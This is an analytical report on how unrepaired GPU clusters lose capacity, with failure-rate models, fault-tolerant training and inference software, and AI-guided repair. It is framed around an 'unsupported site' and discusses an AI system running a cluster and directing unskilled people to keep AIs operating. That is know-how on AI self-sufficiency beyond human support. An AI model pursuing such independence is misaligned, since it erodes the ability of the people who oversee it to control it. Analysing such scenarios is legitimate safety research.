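Applied to the 128 servers, this gives the average time until too few are left.

| Servers the job needs | 0.5% lost per month | 2% lost per month | 5% lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no spares) | 47 days | 12 days | 5 days |
| 112 (16 spares) | 28 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 64 (64 spares) | 12 years | 35 months | 14 months |

A small reserve of spare servers makes a training run much more likely to finish. Reflection AI's main training run took 22 days. At a failure rate of 2% a month, the example cluster would lose about two servers in that time. If permanent server failures were the only risk, a run of that length would probably fail without spares and almost certainly finish with eight. Training one model after another for several years would require jobs that can run on fewer servers as the cluster shrinks.

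A bigger cluster declines by the same percentage each month but has more servers left at the end. To have 64 working servers after three years, a site losing 2% a month would need to start with about 132, and a site losing 5% a month would need about 400.

### Early defects, wear and uneven hardware

The loss rate probably changes as hardware ages, although assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculation. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, adds three failure rates: one for manufacturing defects that decays exponentially, one that is constant, and one for wear that rises as a power of the hardware's age. A constant average is appropriate only while the constant rate dominates.

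Suppose that, in the 2% scenario, defects add losses of 3% a month when the hardware is new, and this extra falls by about two-thirds every three months. Wear adds losses that rise with the cube of age and reach 2% a month by the end of the third year. The cluster would then have 92, 70 and 47 servers after one, two and three years, instead of 100, 79 and 62. The added rates are invented, because no published record gives them for current GPU servers. Under these assumptions, early defects cause most of their losses in the first year, and wear has little effect until the third.

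How a cluster declines therefore depends partly on its age when support ends. After a year of normal operation, technicians will already have replaced most of the defective parts, whereas a site that installs new servers without support has to deal with the defects itself.

Failure rates also differ between servers. *SSH-Net (2026)*, a statistical study of the Titan supercomputer, covers 19,319 GPUs and counts only the first failure of each. Memory errors caused 3,093 of these failures, and lost connections to the rest of the server caused 1,127. GPUs in the top section of a cabinet failed more often than those at the bottom. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* reports many more failures in Titan's older batch of GPUs.

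For a given average failure rate, slightly more servers survive in the long run if some are more reliable than others. Suppose half of the 128 servers fail at 1% a month and the other half at 3%. After three years about 66 would be left, rather than the 62 expected if all failed at 2%, because the less reliable servers tend to fail first. But a cluster built from one bad batch would decline faster than the average rate predicts. According to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, both kinds of Titan failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the GPU boards. A defect like that can affect every board of the same design, including the spares.

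### Switches, pumps and other shared parts

The calculations so far treat each server as if it stood alone, but servers share switches, power feeds and cooling.

Couto and colleagues simulated networks of about 3,400 servers while removing switches or links at random. In a "fat-tree", a common design with many paths between switches but only one link to each server, the share of servers cut off equalled the share of links or switches that had failed. With 30% of the links gone, 70% of the servers could still be reached. The weak point was the edge switch, which servers plug into directly. One failed edge switch cut off 12 servers in their fat-tree and 48 in a more traditional three-layer network. Both designs had alternative paths above the edge switches.

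Other designs held up better because each server had more than one network port. One of them, BCube, kept at least 84% of its servers connected when 40% of the links were broken, though it needed more cables and switches.

In a fat-tree, the surviving fractions of servers and switches multiply. If the example cluster lost 2% of its servers and 1% of its switches a month, it would have about 43 usable servers after three years, compared with 62 if no switches failed. The loss from switch failures is one of the easier ones to reverse, however. Dead servers leave working switch ports unused, and someone with little training could move a healthy server's cable to one of them, although the network settings might also need changing.

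GPU clusters do not fit the 2015 model exactly. Each server in Meta's research clusters had several links, and GPUs in the same position in different servers connected to the same switch. If one switch failed, up to 20 servers would probably each lose one link and keep the others. Couto and colleagues would count those servers as connected, but a synchronous training job might still have to leave them out or slow down to their speed.

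For shared faults in general, Turyshev's papers on orbital data centres use a simple correction:

λ(total) = λ + φ × λ(shared)

Here λ is the rate at which individual units fail, λ(shared) is the rate of shared failures, and φ is the fraction of the cluster that each shared failure removes. Suppose the 128 servers depend on eight pumps, each cooling 16 servers, and each pump fails permanently at a rate of 0.1 a year. Together the pumps fail 0.8 times a year, and each failure removes an eighth of the cluster, which adds 0.1 to the yearly loss rate. In the 2% scenario, this lowers the average number of servers still working after three years from 62 to 46.

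If a single pump with the same failure rate replaced the eight, the average would still be 46 running servers, but no cluster would end up near that number. There is a 74% chance that the pump survives and about 62 servers are running, and a 26% chance that it fails and none are. The average is therefore a poor predictor for a small site with a single pump, switch or power feed. At a site with technicians and a spare pump, the same fault might stop the servers for a few hours.

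### Building working servers out of broken ones

Most of the parts in a failed server usually still work. For example, 20 eight-GPU servers with one failed GPU each contain 140 good GPUs, enough to fill 17 servers with four left over. A technician would take 17 good GPUs from three of the servers and use them to replace the failed ones in the other 17.

Rebuilding failed servers from each other's working parts could offset most of the early decline in the 2% scenario. About 28 of the 128 servers fail in the first year. If every fault were a single bad GPU, a technician could turn those 28 into 24 complete servers, and the cluster would end the year with about 124 servers instead of 100. This is an upper limit, because GPUs accounted for only 28% of the causes among Meta's worst servers and the calculation leaves out mistakes and new failures in the rebuilt machines.

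The mix of faults determines how many broken servers can be restored by swapping parts. If ten servers have a dead GPU baseboard and ten others have a dead network card, swapping parts gives ten working servers. If all 20 have a dead baseboard, it gives none, even if their GPUs still work. A cluster without spare parts will eventually run short of whichever part fails most often, while other usable parts pile up.

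Turyshev expects cannibalisation to be worthwhile even at a modest scale because it requires little equipment. The harder requirements are knowledge and care, since someone has to identify the faulty part, remove a good one without damaging it, and test the result. Connectors also wear out a little each time someone unplugs them. Turyshev adds that a spare part of unknown configuration does not count as available capacity, and parts pulled from dead servers could easily end up in that category. The calculation therefore applies to a site that has lost its supply of parts but kept its technicians, because the 28 servers would stay broken if the site had lost both.

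### Repair time and the size of the reserve

The number of servers out of use at any moment is roughly the number that fail each day multiplied by the number of days each takes to return to service. If repairs are fast, few servers are out of use at once, even in a very large cluster.

*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates this process for a job that needs 4,096 servers. In the model, a failed server goes first to automated repair, which takes two hours on average, and sometimes then to manual repair, which takes two days. Some repairs, including 40% of the automated ones, fail even though the server is marked as fixed. A working pool supplies immediate replacements, and a second pool of 200 servers runs less important jobs until the main job needs them. If both pools run out, the job stalls until repaired servers come back.

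Pattabiraman and colleagues found that a few dozen extra servers were enough. They recommend 32, although the pool size they give, 4,160, is 64 more than the job needs. Either number is under 2% of the cluster. The time needed to restart the job had a much larger effect on total training time than the failure rate or the manual repair time. Changing the failure rate made little difference, as did raising the repair time from two days to three. They think this is because the system had ample reserves and repaired servers came back quickly, and they warn that other configurations might behave differently.

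The default settings are hypothetical and imply at least 41 server failures a day, a higher rate per server than in Meta's Llama 3 run. If 80% of the repairs are automated, the average repair takes about 11 hours, so only about 20 to 35 servers are out at once. Without manual repair, the other 20% of failures would permanently remove at least eight servers a day. The two pools together hold 264 spare servers, so the job would stall within about five weeks.

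Slow repair is far better than none. If a server's average time to permanent failure is *L* and a replacement takes *T* to arrive, the long-run share of servers in service is *L* / (*L* + *T*). At a loss of 2% a month, *L* is about 50 months, so a site that waited six months for every replacement would keep about 89% of its servers running indefinitely. Without replacements, the site would fall below 89% in its sixth month and continue to decline.

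A stock of complete spare servers can replace failed ones for a while. Turyshev sizes the stock as μ + 2.33 × √μ, where μ is the expected number of failures before the next delivery. This gives about a 99% chance that the spares will last until then. If 2% of servers fail each month, a site that keeps all 128 running for a year can expect about 31 failures and would need about 44 spares. A cluster ten times as large would need about 350, or 27% of its size instead of 34%, because random variation in the number of failures is proportionally smaller in a larger cluster. The formula does not cover a shared defect that uses up many spares at once, so Turyshev recommends adding a full set of replacements for each such event that the site could not otherwise repair.

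### Why failures may not limit large companies

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of AI training runs. Its calculation uses the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run, one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes. Training becomes impractical when saving a checkpoint takes about as long as the time between failures. With Llama 3's estimated save time of 2.5 seconds, a cluster would reach that point at around 70 million GPUs.

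Epoch AI calculates that the limit rises to about 560 million GPUs if each GPU's state is copied into the memory of four others, which is faster than saving it to disks. Letting the model grow with the cluster raises the limit into the billions or beyond, because a larger cluster has more network capacity for making copies.

Some of the analysis is optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that Meta lost 2.1% of its training time to checkpoints and failures, but Meta reported effective training time of just over 90%. The 2.1% includes time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work, but not time spent restarting. Still, the limits are so far above the size of any existing cluster that errors this large hardly affect the conclusion.

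The argument also depends on a supply of working servers. Epoch AI expects 20 server failures an hour in a cluster of a million GPUs, or 125,000 servers. If a replacement takes a day, the site needs a reserve of 480 servers, about 0.4% of the total. That percentage depends only on the failure rate per server and the replacement time, so it is the same for a cluster of any size. This is a good reason to believe the conclusion for companies with technicians and suppliers. Epoch AI adds that the loss would stay below 1% even if replacement took several days, but by its own figures the loss would reach 1% at a replacement time of about two and a half days.

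If nobody replaces anything, the reserve of 480 is empty after 24 hours. That assumes every failed server stays out of service, which is too pessimistic. If only permanent failures used up the reserve, it would last between 5 and 13 days. After that, the cluster would shrink by the same monthly percentage as a cluster with 128 servers.

Epoch AI's conclusion about checkpoints also applies to a small cluster at an unsupported site, which has far fewer interruptions, but its conclusion about spares does not. Copying checkpoints into other GPUs' memory does not protect them when the whole site loses power, because every copy is lost at once. Epoch AI excludes power cuts, fires and storms from its failure rate and says that recovering from them requires checkpoints in remote storage. A site with frequent power cuts would have to save checkpoints to disks, which would wear out like the rest of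 the hardware and could not be replaced without spare parts.

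## Tests of software that works around broken hardware

The calculations above assume that a failed server is lost and that a training job needs a fixed number of servers. Software can remove these constraints by letting a job continue on fewer servers or keep using the seven working GPUs in a server where one has failed. It can also restart a job faster, but that matters less at a small site. The example cluster of 128 servers is interrupted every 29 to 82 hours, so cutting the restart from ten minutes to one would save at most about half a percent of its time.

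Much of the recent research is about faster restarts, and most of it assumes that spare servers are available. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swaps a spare into a running job in under 40 seconds, on up to 512 A100s. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training on the Aurora supercomputer, where each run starts with extra "buffer" servers. *Leto* keeps the training state in memory on the same machines, and in tests on up to 72 A100s it recovered at least 3.6 times faster than the best alternatives. It can do this only if the hardware still works, and for a broken server it uses ordinary checkpoints and a spare.

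### Training with a group missing

Meta's fault-tolerant method divides a cluster into groups called replicas. Each replica holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After every step the replicas add up their gradients, the corrections to the model that each has calculated from its data, and all apply the same total. Normally one failed GPU stops every replica. Salpekar and colleagues changed what happens after a failure:

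1. The other replicas wait 60 seconds, about three times the length of a normal step, before treating the silent replica as failed.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its GPUs finished exchanging gradients. If they did, it updates its model and moves on. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. The survivors continue training while the failed replica gets a replacement for its broken server and restarts.
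4. The returning replica copies the current state from a healthy one while the others train the next step. It has done no training in that step, so it sends a gradient of zero. Adding zero leaves the total unchanged, and once every replica has applied that total they all hold the same model.

Meta tested such software once at full scale, on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings, arranged as 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. When the engineers killed one replica, training stalled for about three minutes, then continued on the other 11 at full speed per GPU. The failed replica's return caused a second stall of about 100 seconds. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a power-smoothing system and a bug. They found fixes for both but had not repeated the test. The paper's main result is a stall of three minutes, compared with ten for a full restart. The three-minute figure seems to include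 the time those fixes should save, because the measured stalls add up to nearly five minutes.

The improvement in effective training time, from 44% to 80%, is a calculation. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and a restart takes ten, only 8 of the 18 minutes are useful. With the new method, all 12 replicas train for 8 minutes, 11 train for 7, and none train for 3, which gives

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

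The 11/18 in the paper is evidently a misprint for 11/12. With the stalls that Meta measured, the result is about 72%. The benefit also depends heavily on the failure rate. At the rate Meta recorded on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of this size would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and the improvement would be from 80% to 93%.

A separate experiment on 256 H100s tested whether missing replicas harm the model. In the harshest trials, three replicas dropped out together for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The model's error fluctuated more in the short term, but the results were indistinguishable from those of an uninterrupted run on the same amount of training data. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each correction) while replicas were missing smoothed the fluctuations. Salpekar and colleagues concede that results from 256 GPUs may not carry over to 100,000. An unsupported site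 would probably be small, however, so 256 is the more relevant size.

Such a site would struggle to supply the replacement server needed in the third step. Without one, a single broken server idles the other 1,023 in its replica. The operator could instead break up one replica and use its servers as spares for the other 11, which would reduce training speed by a twelfth. At 0.3 to 0.7 permanent failures per 1,000 server-days, those spares would last roughly four to nine months before the operator had to break up another replica.

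Smaller replicas waste less, but each must have enough memory for the whole model. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual size as 128 to 2,000 GPUs. The example cluster of 1,024 GPUs could hold eight replicas of the smallest size. If it lost 2% of its servers a month, it would have enough for six replicas after one year and three after three years. Training would continue, though much more slowly, whereas a job that needed 112 of the 128 servers would have stopped after about seven months.

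In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid even the brief loss of a replica by having replicas duplicate some of each other's work. This takes two to three times as much computation, and they tested it only in simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs. A small site with a failure every day or two would have little reason to do that much extra computation.

All these methods require the broken server to be identified first. Meta has diagnostic software that does this for jobs that hang. Its engineers injected about 1,500 failures into test jobs, and the software identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Injected failures are probably easier to find than silent data corruption.

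### How tightly linked GPUs magnify a failure

Within a replica, GPUs depend on each other even more closely. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across a group of GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's result, and the group combines the parts before starting the next layer. This requires very fast connections, so the GPUs are usually joined by NVLink, either the eight in a server or several dozen in a rack. If one GPU fails, a piece of every layer is missing and the whole group stops.

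Larger groups therefore lose more to each failure. If a fraction *f* of GPUs has failed at random, the share of groups of size *g* with no failed GPU is (1 − *f*)^*g*.

| GPUs failed | Intact groups of 8 | Intact groups of 32 | Intact groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% | 4% |

Arfeen and colleagues also report 94% for groups of 64 with 0.1% of GPUs failed, though their abstract gives the loss as nearly 10%. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, have a similar problem. According to *Morphlux* (2025), when one chip fails, Google's system has to move a large job from the whole rack to an unused one.

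Nonuniform tensor parallelism lets a damaged group of GPUs continue training. If two of a group's 32 GPUs fail, the software divides each layer among the remaining 30. Each of these GPUs then holds a different slice of the model from the GPUs in healthy groups, so the software rearranges the healthy groups' gradients to match before the groups exchange them. The damaged group is also slower. To keep it from delaying the others, the software gives it less data per step, or the rack supplies its GPUs with up to 30% more power to speed them up. The second option requires a new rack design with stronger power supplies and cooling.

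The large-scale results come from a simulation of about 32,000 B200s in groups of 32. Leaving out everything a failure affected slowed training by up to 12%. Nonuniform tensor parallelism reduced the slowdown to 3%, and extra power reduced it to less than 1%. To train without ever pausing, the simulated cluster needed 90 spare groups with the ordinary method, 16 with the new one, and none with extra power. Arfeen and colleagues checked that their simulator closely matched real training on up to 512 GPUs, but they tested the method itself on only two servers with eight A100s each, where it slowed training by less than 1%.

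These results assume that broken hardware is repaired. The simulation takes its failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run and returns broken hardware to service after three or five days and clears software faults in three hours, so no more than about 0.4% of the GPUs are ever out at once. At the permanent failure rates estimated earlier, 0.9% to 2.1% of servers a month, an unrepaired cluster would pass that level within two weeks. The method would still help after that, perhaps more than before, but the simulated groups could shrink only from 32 GPUs to 28. The main results also assume that a failed GPU puts no others out of service, but Arfeen and colleagues note that in rack-sized systems it is often simpler to switch off the whole server.

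### Inference on separate servers

Inference avoids most of this dependence when each server holds a whole model. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 weeks of operation of an NVIDIA cluster with 918 GPUs. The cluster ran about 150 separate copies of various models, most on eight GPUs or fewer. The copies restarted 5,762 times, or about 46 times a day, and half of the restarts took less than 3.5 minutes. The total loss was 2,967 of about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 0.1%.

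At least 77% of these restarts left the GPUs unharmed, and only three incidents required a GPU reset. The count covers only copies that restarted in place. It would miss a server that never came back, so it does not show that permanent hardware failures were rare.

The surviving servers can take over a failed server's requests only if they have spare capacity. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues sent two servers more requests than one could handle, then stopped one of them for 148 seconds. The typical wait for the first word of an answer rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20 seconds, and six requests failed. If the server never returned, the queue would keep growing until someone reduced the demand. Work without deadlines, such as processing a fixed set of documents, would take longer.

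A server with a dead GPU can often still do useful work. Standard inference software splits a model across one, two, four or eight GPUs, so a server with seven good ones uses only four. Using all seven is awkward because a model such as Llama-3.1-70B divides part of its work into eight equal units, so one GPU gets two units and the other six wait for it. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives each GPU one unit and divides the eighth by request, so each GPU handles it for different users.

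The test used one server of eight H100 GPUs to simulate eight servers losing and regaining GPUs according to a record from Google's cloud. Average output was 28% higher than with standard software for Llama-3.1-70B and 71% higher for the larger Mixtral-8x22B. These outputs were 95% and 92% of what would be expected from the number of working GPUs. To fit in memory, the Llama model needs at least three of these GPUs and Mixtral needs at least five. With standard software, Mixtral stops at the first failure because the software drops from eight GPUs to four, which is too few to hold the model.

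Software that works around broken hardware can replace some of a technician's work. In the earlier example, a technician turned 20 servers with one dead GPU each into 17 complete ones. At 95% efficiency, the 20 damaged servers would produce about as much as 16.6 complete ones without anyone opening a machine. The software works only if the server still starts and its other GPUs can still communicate, so it cannot help with a failed baseboard. For network faults, *R2CC* (2025) describes software that sends traffic around a failed link, which could keep a server with one dead network card in use.

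### Inference on one model spread over many chips

Some operators spread a single model over dozens or hundreds of chips to serve more users at lower cost. They do this mainly with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each word. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) reports that in many such systems, the entire job restarts when one worker fails.

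Huawei's *ReviveMoE* avoids the restart and is designed to keep working if the failed chip never returns. When the software detects that a chip has stopped sending its regular signal, it pauses the others. It moves the failed chip's requests elsewhere and rebuilds the communication groups without that chip. It then loads a version of the computation prepared in advance for one fewer chip. If other chips hold copies of the lost experts, the software uses those. Otherwise it can reassign a chip from other duties and load the experts from disk, or run without them.

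Huawei's engineers simulated the failure of one chip in an 80-chip system running DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A full restart took 83.1 seconds, while the new recovery method took 10.2 seconds. Recovery took about 53 seconds when a chip had to be switched from another role and load the lost experts, which are specialized parts of the model. Preparing the computation from scratch takes 12.9 minutes, so after each failure the system would need to prepare in advance for the next one.

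DeepSeek V3 could lose a few experts with little harm. Removing the most-used 1/32 of them lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 68.3% to 68.1%. Removing the most-used quarter lowered the average to 62.5%, and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 64% to 32%. The harm was smaller when the experts removed were chosen regardless of how often the model used them, which is closer to what random hardware failures would do. Even with half of the experts gone, the average was 63.1%.

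Each failure interrupts far more work in this arrangement than on separate servers. When one of NVIDIA's 150 copies restarted, the others kept running, whereas a chip failure in Huawei's system pauses all 80 chips. The system also needs enough working chips to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3 would fill at least 11 of Huawei's 64-gigabyte chips, not counting the memory needed to serve users. The model would fit on a single eight-GPU B200 server, so a site with such servers could avoid the larger interruptions by giving up some efficiency.

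### What happens when nothing is repaired

This software saves working time and uses healthy parts that would otherwise sit idle, but it does not repair broken ones, so the number of healthy parts keeps falling. Most of the designs also assume that the lost capacity will come back. Meta's failed replica waits for new GPUs, and *LUMEN* (2026), a recovery system for inference, assumes that every failed worker will return once it has reloaded the model.

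The tests involved few simultaneous failures: one replica of 12 in Meta's full-scale run, one chip of 80 at Huawei, and at most three GPUs of eight in the work by Xu and colleagues. None covered a cluster that had permanently lost a third of its servers and some of its switches and storage. *ReviveMoE* also does not handle chips that slow down without failing, and these would probably become more common as hardware aged.

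How a cluster declines depends on its workload:

| Workload | As machines fail | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with a whole model on each server | Output falls roughly in line with the number of working GPUs | No server has enough working GPUs for the model |
| Inference with one model spread over many chips | Each failure causes a pause, then output or accuracy falls slightly | The remaining chips cannot hold the model |
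| Training in replicas | Speed falls by one replica at a time | Too few servers remain for one replica |
| Training on a fixed number of servers | Speed holds while spares last | A server fails permanently and no spare is left |

A training job on a fixed number of servers can often restart from a checkpoint in a smaller configuration, if somebody knows how to set it up. An AI system running the cluster could plausibly do this itself, since the work is programming rather than physical repair. The programs are also not large, and the inference software that Xu and colleagues wrote has about 7,000 lines.

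## What repair technicians do, and what AI guidance or robots could replace

Software can route work around a failed GPU, but the GPU stays out of service until somebody repairs its server. The steps of a repair, from diagnosis to retesting, require very different levels of skill, so an AI system could take over some of them well before the rest.

### The work in a repair

In Google's early data centres, according to Wen and colleagues, engineers and technicians relied on their own experience to decide what to try on a broken machine. As Google added machines, it standardised the possible actions and wrote simple rules for choosing between them. The rules grew into a program with many hundreds of entries. When a test fails, the matching rules add to a "badness" score for the parts that might be responsible, and the technician works on the part with the highest score. Software was therefore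 making most of Google's diagnoses before the company tried AI.

The physical work ranges from trivial to very delicate, sometimes within a single repair. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's technicians repair a faulty fibre link. They start by reseating the transceiver, which restarts it and can improve a corroded contact. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the cable. An 800-gigabit link uses eight fibres in one connector, and the technician has to inspect and clean each one. They then replace the transceiver, and after that the cable, which usually means laying fibre beside and above the racks. If the link still fails, they replace the network card or the switch.

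Such a repair usually takes days at Microsoft, or hours if it is urgent. Much of that time is spent waiting, and at Google, machines wait longer for a technician than they spend in testing. A small site with someone always on hand could be quicker than either company.

Repairs also cause new faults. A technician who pushes cables aside to reach a part can make the neighbouring links lose data, and sometimes the damage is permanent. Many faults are also intermittent. Dirt on a fibre may interrupt the link only at certain temperatures or when something vibrates, so a machine can pass its tests and fail again the next day. Software runs the tests, so this step takes hardly any skill, but diagnosing a recurring fault can take a lot.

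Some maintenance involves no physical work. In a 2024 account of how it maintains its GPU clusters, Meta counts more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation and more than 50 components whose software or firmware it updates. Meta's software takes a few servers out of use, installs any updates due, checks the servers, returns them to work and moves on to the next group. Different servers therefore run different versions for a while, which requires careful testing and close work with vendors.

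A small cluster avoids much of this trouble. Meta notes that smaller operators can often update everything at the same time, and an isolated operator could stop updating. An AI system could install any updates that the manufacturer still supplied.

### How much labour a small cluster needs

A small site needs little repair work. At the estimated 0.3 to 0.7 permanent failures per 1,000 server-days, the example cluster of 128 servers would have between 14 and 33 broken servers a year. If each needed three four-hour visits, repairs would take about 170 to 400 hours a year, less than a quarter of one technician's working time.

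The three visits are a guess, but Turyshev's model of a data centre in orbit implies a similar workload. It assumes about 70 unplanned repairs per megawatt per year, including repairs to spacecraft parts, and the average robot operation takes about an hour and a half. If the example cluster consisted of DGX B300 servers, it would draw about 1.8 megawatts and need roughly 190 hours of unplanned repairs a year at those rates. Most of the work in the model is planned replacement of ageing equipment, which an unsupported site would have to do without.

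These estimates leave out the building's power and cooling. They also don't account for the main risk of a tiny staff, which is that the only technician falls ill or leaves. One person with the right skills has plenty of time to repair 128 servers.

Large operators need many more people. Meta says it is short of skilled workers, and it runs training programmes meant to produce thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). These trades mostly construct and run the building around the servers.

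### How HardwareDx chooses a repair

HardwareDx, the AI system that now directs many of Google's repairs, works on one machine at a time. When a machine fails its stress tests, the system goes through these steps:

1. It draws up a map of the machine, with a point for each part and a line for each physical connection. It attaches every test result, temperature reading and error message to the part that produced it. The map of an H100 server typically has about 1,600 points.
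2. A neural network passes information along the lines, so that a symptom in one part can count as evidence about another. It then gives each of the hundred-odd replaceable parts a probability of being faulty.
3. For every part above 50%, the system looks up the next action in a fixed plan. The plan for a processor is to reseat it, then swap it, then swap the motherboard.
4. If the machine still fails its tests after the repair, the earlier actions become part of the evidence for the next attempt.

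The map matters because the part that seems to have failed is often fine. When an H100 server loses contact with one GPU, that GPU is usually at fault. But if it loses two that share an internal connection, the fault is probably in the connection. If the two don't share one, the fault is probably in the GPUs or the board that holds them. When several GPUs were missing, HardwareDx recommended repairing the connection 76% of the time and the GPUs themselves only 8.5% of the time, so an owner who replaced the missing GPUs would usually have discarded working parts.

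Wen and colleagues report that, judged against the opinions of Google's experts, more than 95% of the parts the system marks as faulty are faulty (precision), and the system finds more than 95% of the faulty parts (recall).

Google also tested the system in live repairs. It randomly assigned half of its H100 machines and a fifth of the machines of one TPU model to HardwareDx and left the others on the old rules. Average downtime was 18.3% lower with HardwareDx over 225 H100 repairs and 16.1% lower over 2,567 TPU repairs. The H100 figure is much less certain than the TPU figure. Its standard error is 7.6 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 33%. A cluster can be handed over once enough of its new machines pass their checks, and the time this took also fell, by 28% for GPUs and 25% for TPUs.

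These results compare one automated system with another, so they don't measure how HardwareDx would do against an experienced technician working alone, or how much worse an untrained person would do without it. The share of cases that the software could diagnose at all is more useful for judging an unsupported site. It rose from 83% to 94% for H100 machines and from 73% to 83% for TPUs, and the remaining cases still needed a person.

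### What the diagnoses depend on

Google could train HardwareDx only because it repairs so many machines. The H100 training data include about 81,000 sequences of failed tests and repairs. A cluster with 14 to 33 broken servers a year would need more than two thousand years to collect that many. Experts also reviewed the full history of 6,780 cases to mark the faulty parts, and this labelling takes many months for each new type of machine.

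An outsider would therefore have to obtain the trained model, and Google treats the fault logs and repair records behind it as confidential. Even Google's model is less accurate on unfamiliar hardware. When NVIDIA's H200 became generally available, HardwareDx diagnosed 72% of cases correctly, compared with 60% for the rules. Four months later it reached 94%.

The system also needs good tests, which engineers design for each type of machine. On one of Google's TPU models, removing the test results lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 96% to 24%. On the H100, the share fell only from 97% to 91%, because error logs, sensors and other diagnostic programs supplied much of the same information. With only the output of field diagnostics, the system got 67% of diagnoses right. The small drop on the H100 is encouraging for owners of standard NVIDIA servers, who would have the sensors and logs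 but not Google's own tests.

A general-purpose AI model might be able to diagnose faults without Google's data by reading manuals and logs and reasoning about them. HardwareDx already uses a language model to interpret error messages, and without it the system's accuracy on one TPU model fell from 99% to 30%. A general model probably wouldn't match 94% at first, but a small site doesn't need it to. If the software couldn't diagnose 6% of failures, the example cluster would have one or two unexplained broken servers a year. At the TPU rate of 17%, it would have between two and six.

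A patient owner could solve some of these problems by moving parts one at a time between a broken server and a healthy one until the fault moves with one of them. This is slow and risks damaging the healthy server. Google hurries because its idle machines cost so much, but an isolated owner might accept a week's delay to save a part.

HardwareDx diagnoses each machine separately, so it does not diagnose the switches and cables between them. This gap matters more for training than for inference. Wen and colleagues mention diagnosing these connections only as a possible extension.

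### Unskilled people with cameras and earpieces

The argument that a site no longer needs local experts depends on separating a technician's knowledge from the physical work. An AI system can supply the knowledge, since it can read the manuals and logs, watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen. People who can do the physical work are easy to find. Any willing adult could therefore repair servers under the AI's direction, and losing trained technicians would hardly matter.

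Cotra and Lee discuss a version of this for the whole AI industry. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions, could sustain a population of AIs. Lee accepts that an AI could, at least in theory, direct them a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he doubts people would accept this arrangement, and he thinks it would require tens of millions of them.

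Cotra is imagining millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with people filling the gaps. Lee still thinks thousands of people would be too few, because the gaps are spread all over the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

This objection has little force for a single cluster, because all of its machines are in one building and people elsewhere still run the mines and make the chips. Lee's other worry, about unwritten knowledge, applies better. He thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories from textbooks. Cotra replies that developers will train AI systems on this kind of knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work things out by trial and error. However, trial and error uses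 up parts at an unsupported site.

Google's technicians already follow a machine's instructions, so HardwareDx comes close to testing the idea. But they are trained, and know how to shut a machine down safely and how a connector feels when it is properly in place. Even so, Wen and colleagues restrict one version of their system to actions that technicians have often taken before, because they worry that an unfamiliar instruction could lead to poor workmanship or to somebody swapping a high-voltage part with the power on. An AI directing a beginner would have to explain everything that Google's technicians already know, which matters more for some repairs than for others.

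A beginner can easily reseat a transceiver. The AI can identify the right port, the camera can confirm it, and the network shows within seconds whether the link is back. The main danger is disturbing the neighbouring cables. Hong and colleagues observe that even technicians struggle to get a finger between them and sometimes pull on the cable instead. Cleaning a fibre is harder and takes special tools, but software can use an image to make the difficult judgement of whether the end is clean. Microsoft's cleaning machine inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person.

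Swapping a GPU board is much riskier. The helper has to disconnect the server, lift out heavy hardware, unfasten the GPU and its heat sink, and press the replacement onto fine contacts without bending any. Static electricity from a hand can ruin the new GPU. Hong and colleagues note that removing heavy parts from a server high in the rack is hard even for a skilled person. An AI can give the steps in order and spot a missing screw, but it can't feel that a connector is slightly out of line. IBM had its own staff on site but left most baseboard repairs to the vendor.

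Still, a cluster with no repairs soon has plenty of dead servers to practise on, so it can tolerate some mistakes. In the earlier example, 28 servers each had one bad GPU, and a perfect technician could combine them into 24 working ones. Suppose a beginner ruined half of the GPUs that they moved. The 28 servers would still yield 21 working ones, because each server taken apart has seven good GPUs to use as spares. Ruining a baseboard would do more harm, since a server can't run any of its GPUs without one. As before, these totals are upper limits.

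Good instructions would not enable a technician to replace a stack of memory on a GPU, because the work would require something close to a chip-packaging factory. Each stack has more than a thousand data connections, too small to solder by hand, inside the package it shares with the processor. Google's system lists only accelerators (GPUs or TPUs) and the trays that hold them as parts it can mark as faulty, not memory stacks. Hong and colleagues consider it impractical to build a spare stack into every GPU. The site therefore needs a whole replacement GPU when a stack fails.

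An AI adviser could therefore replace much of a missing technician's knowledge. It would help less at a site that had lost its supply of parts, where good advice mainly prevents people from wasting the parts they have left.

### Robots in the laboratory

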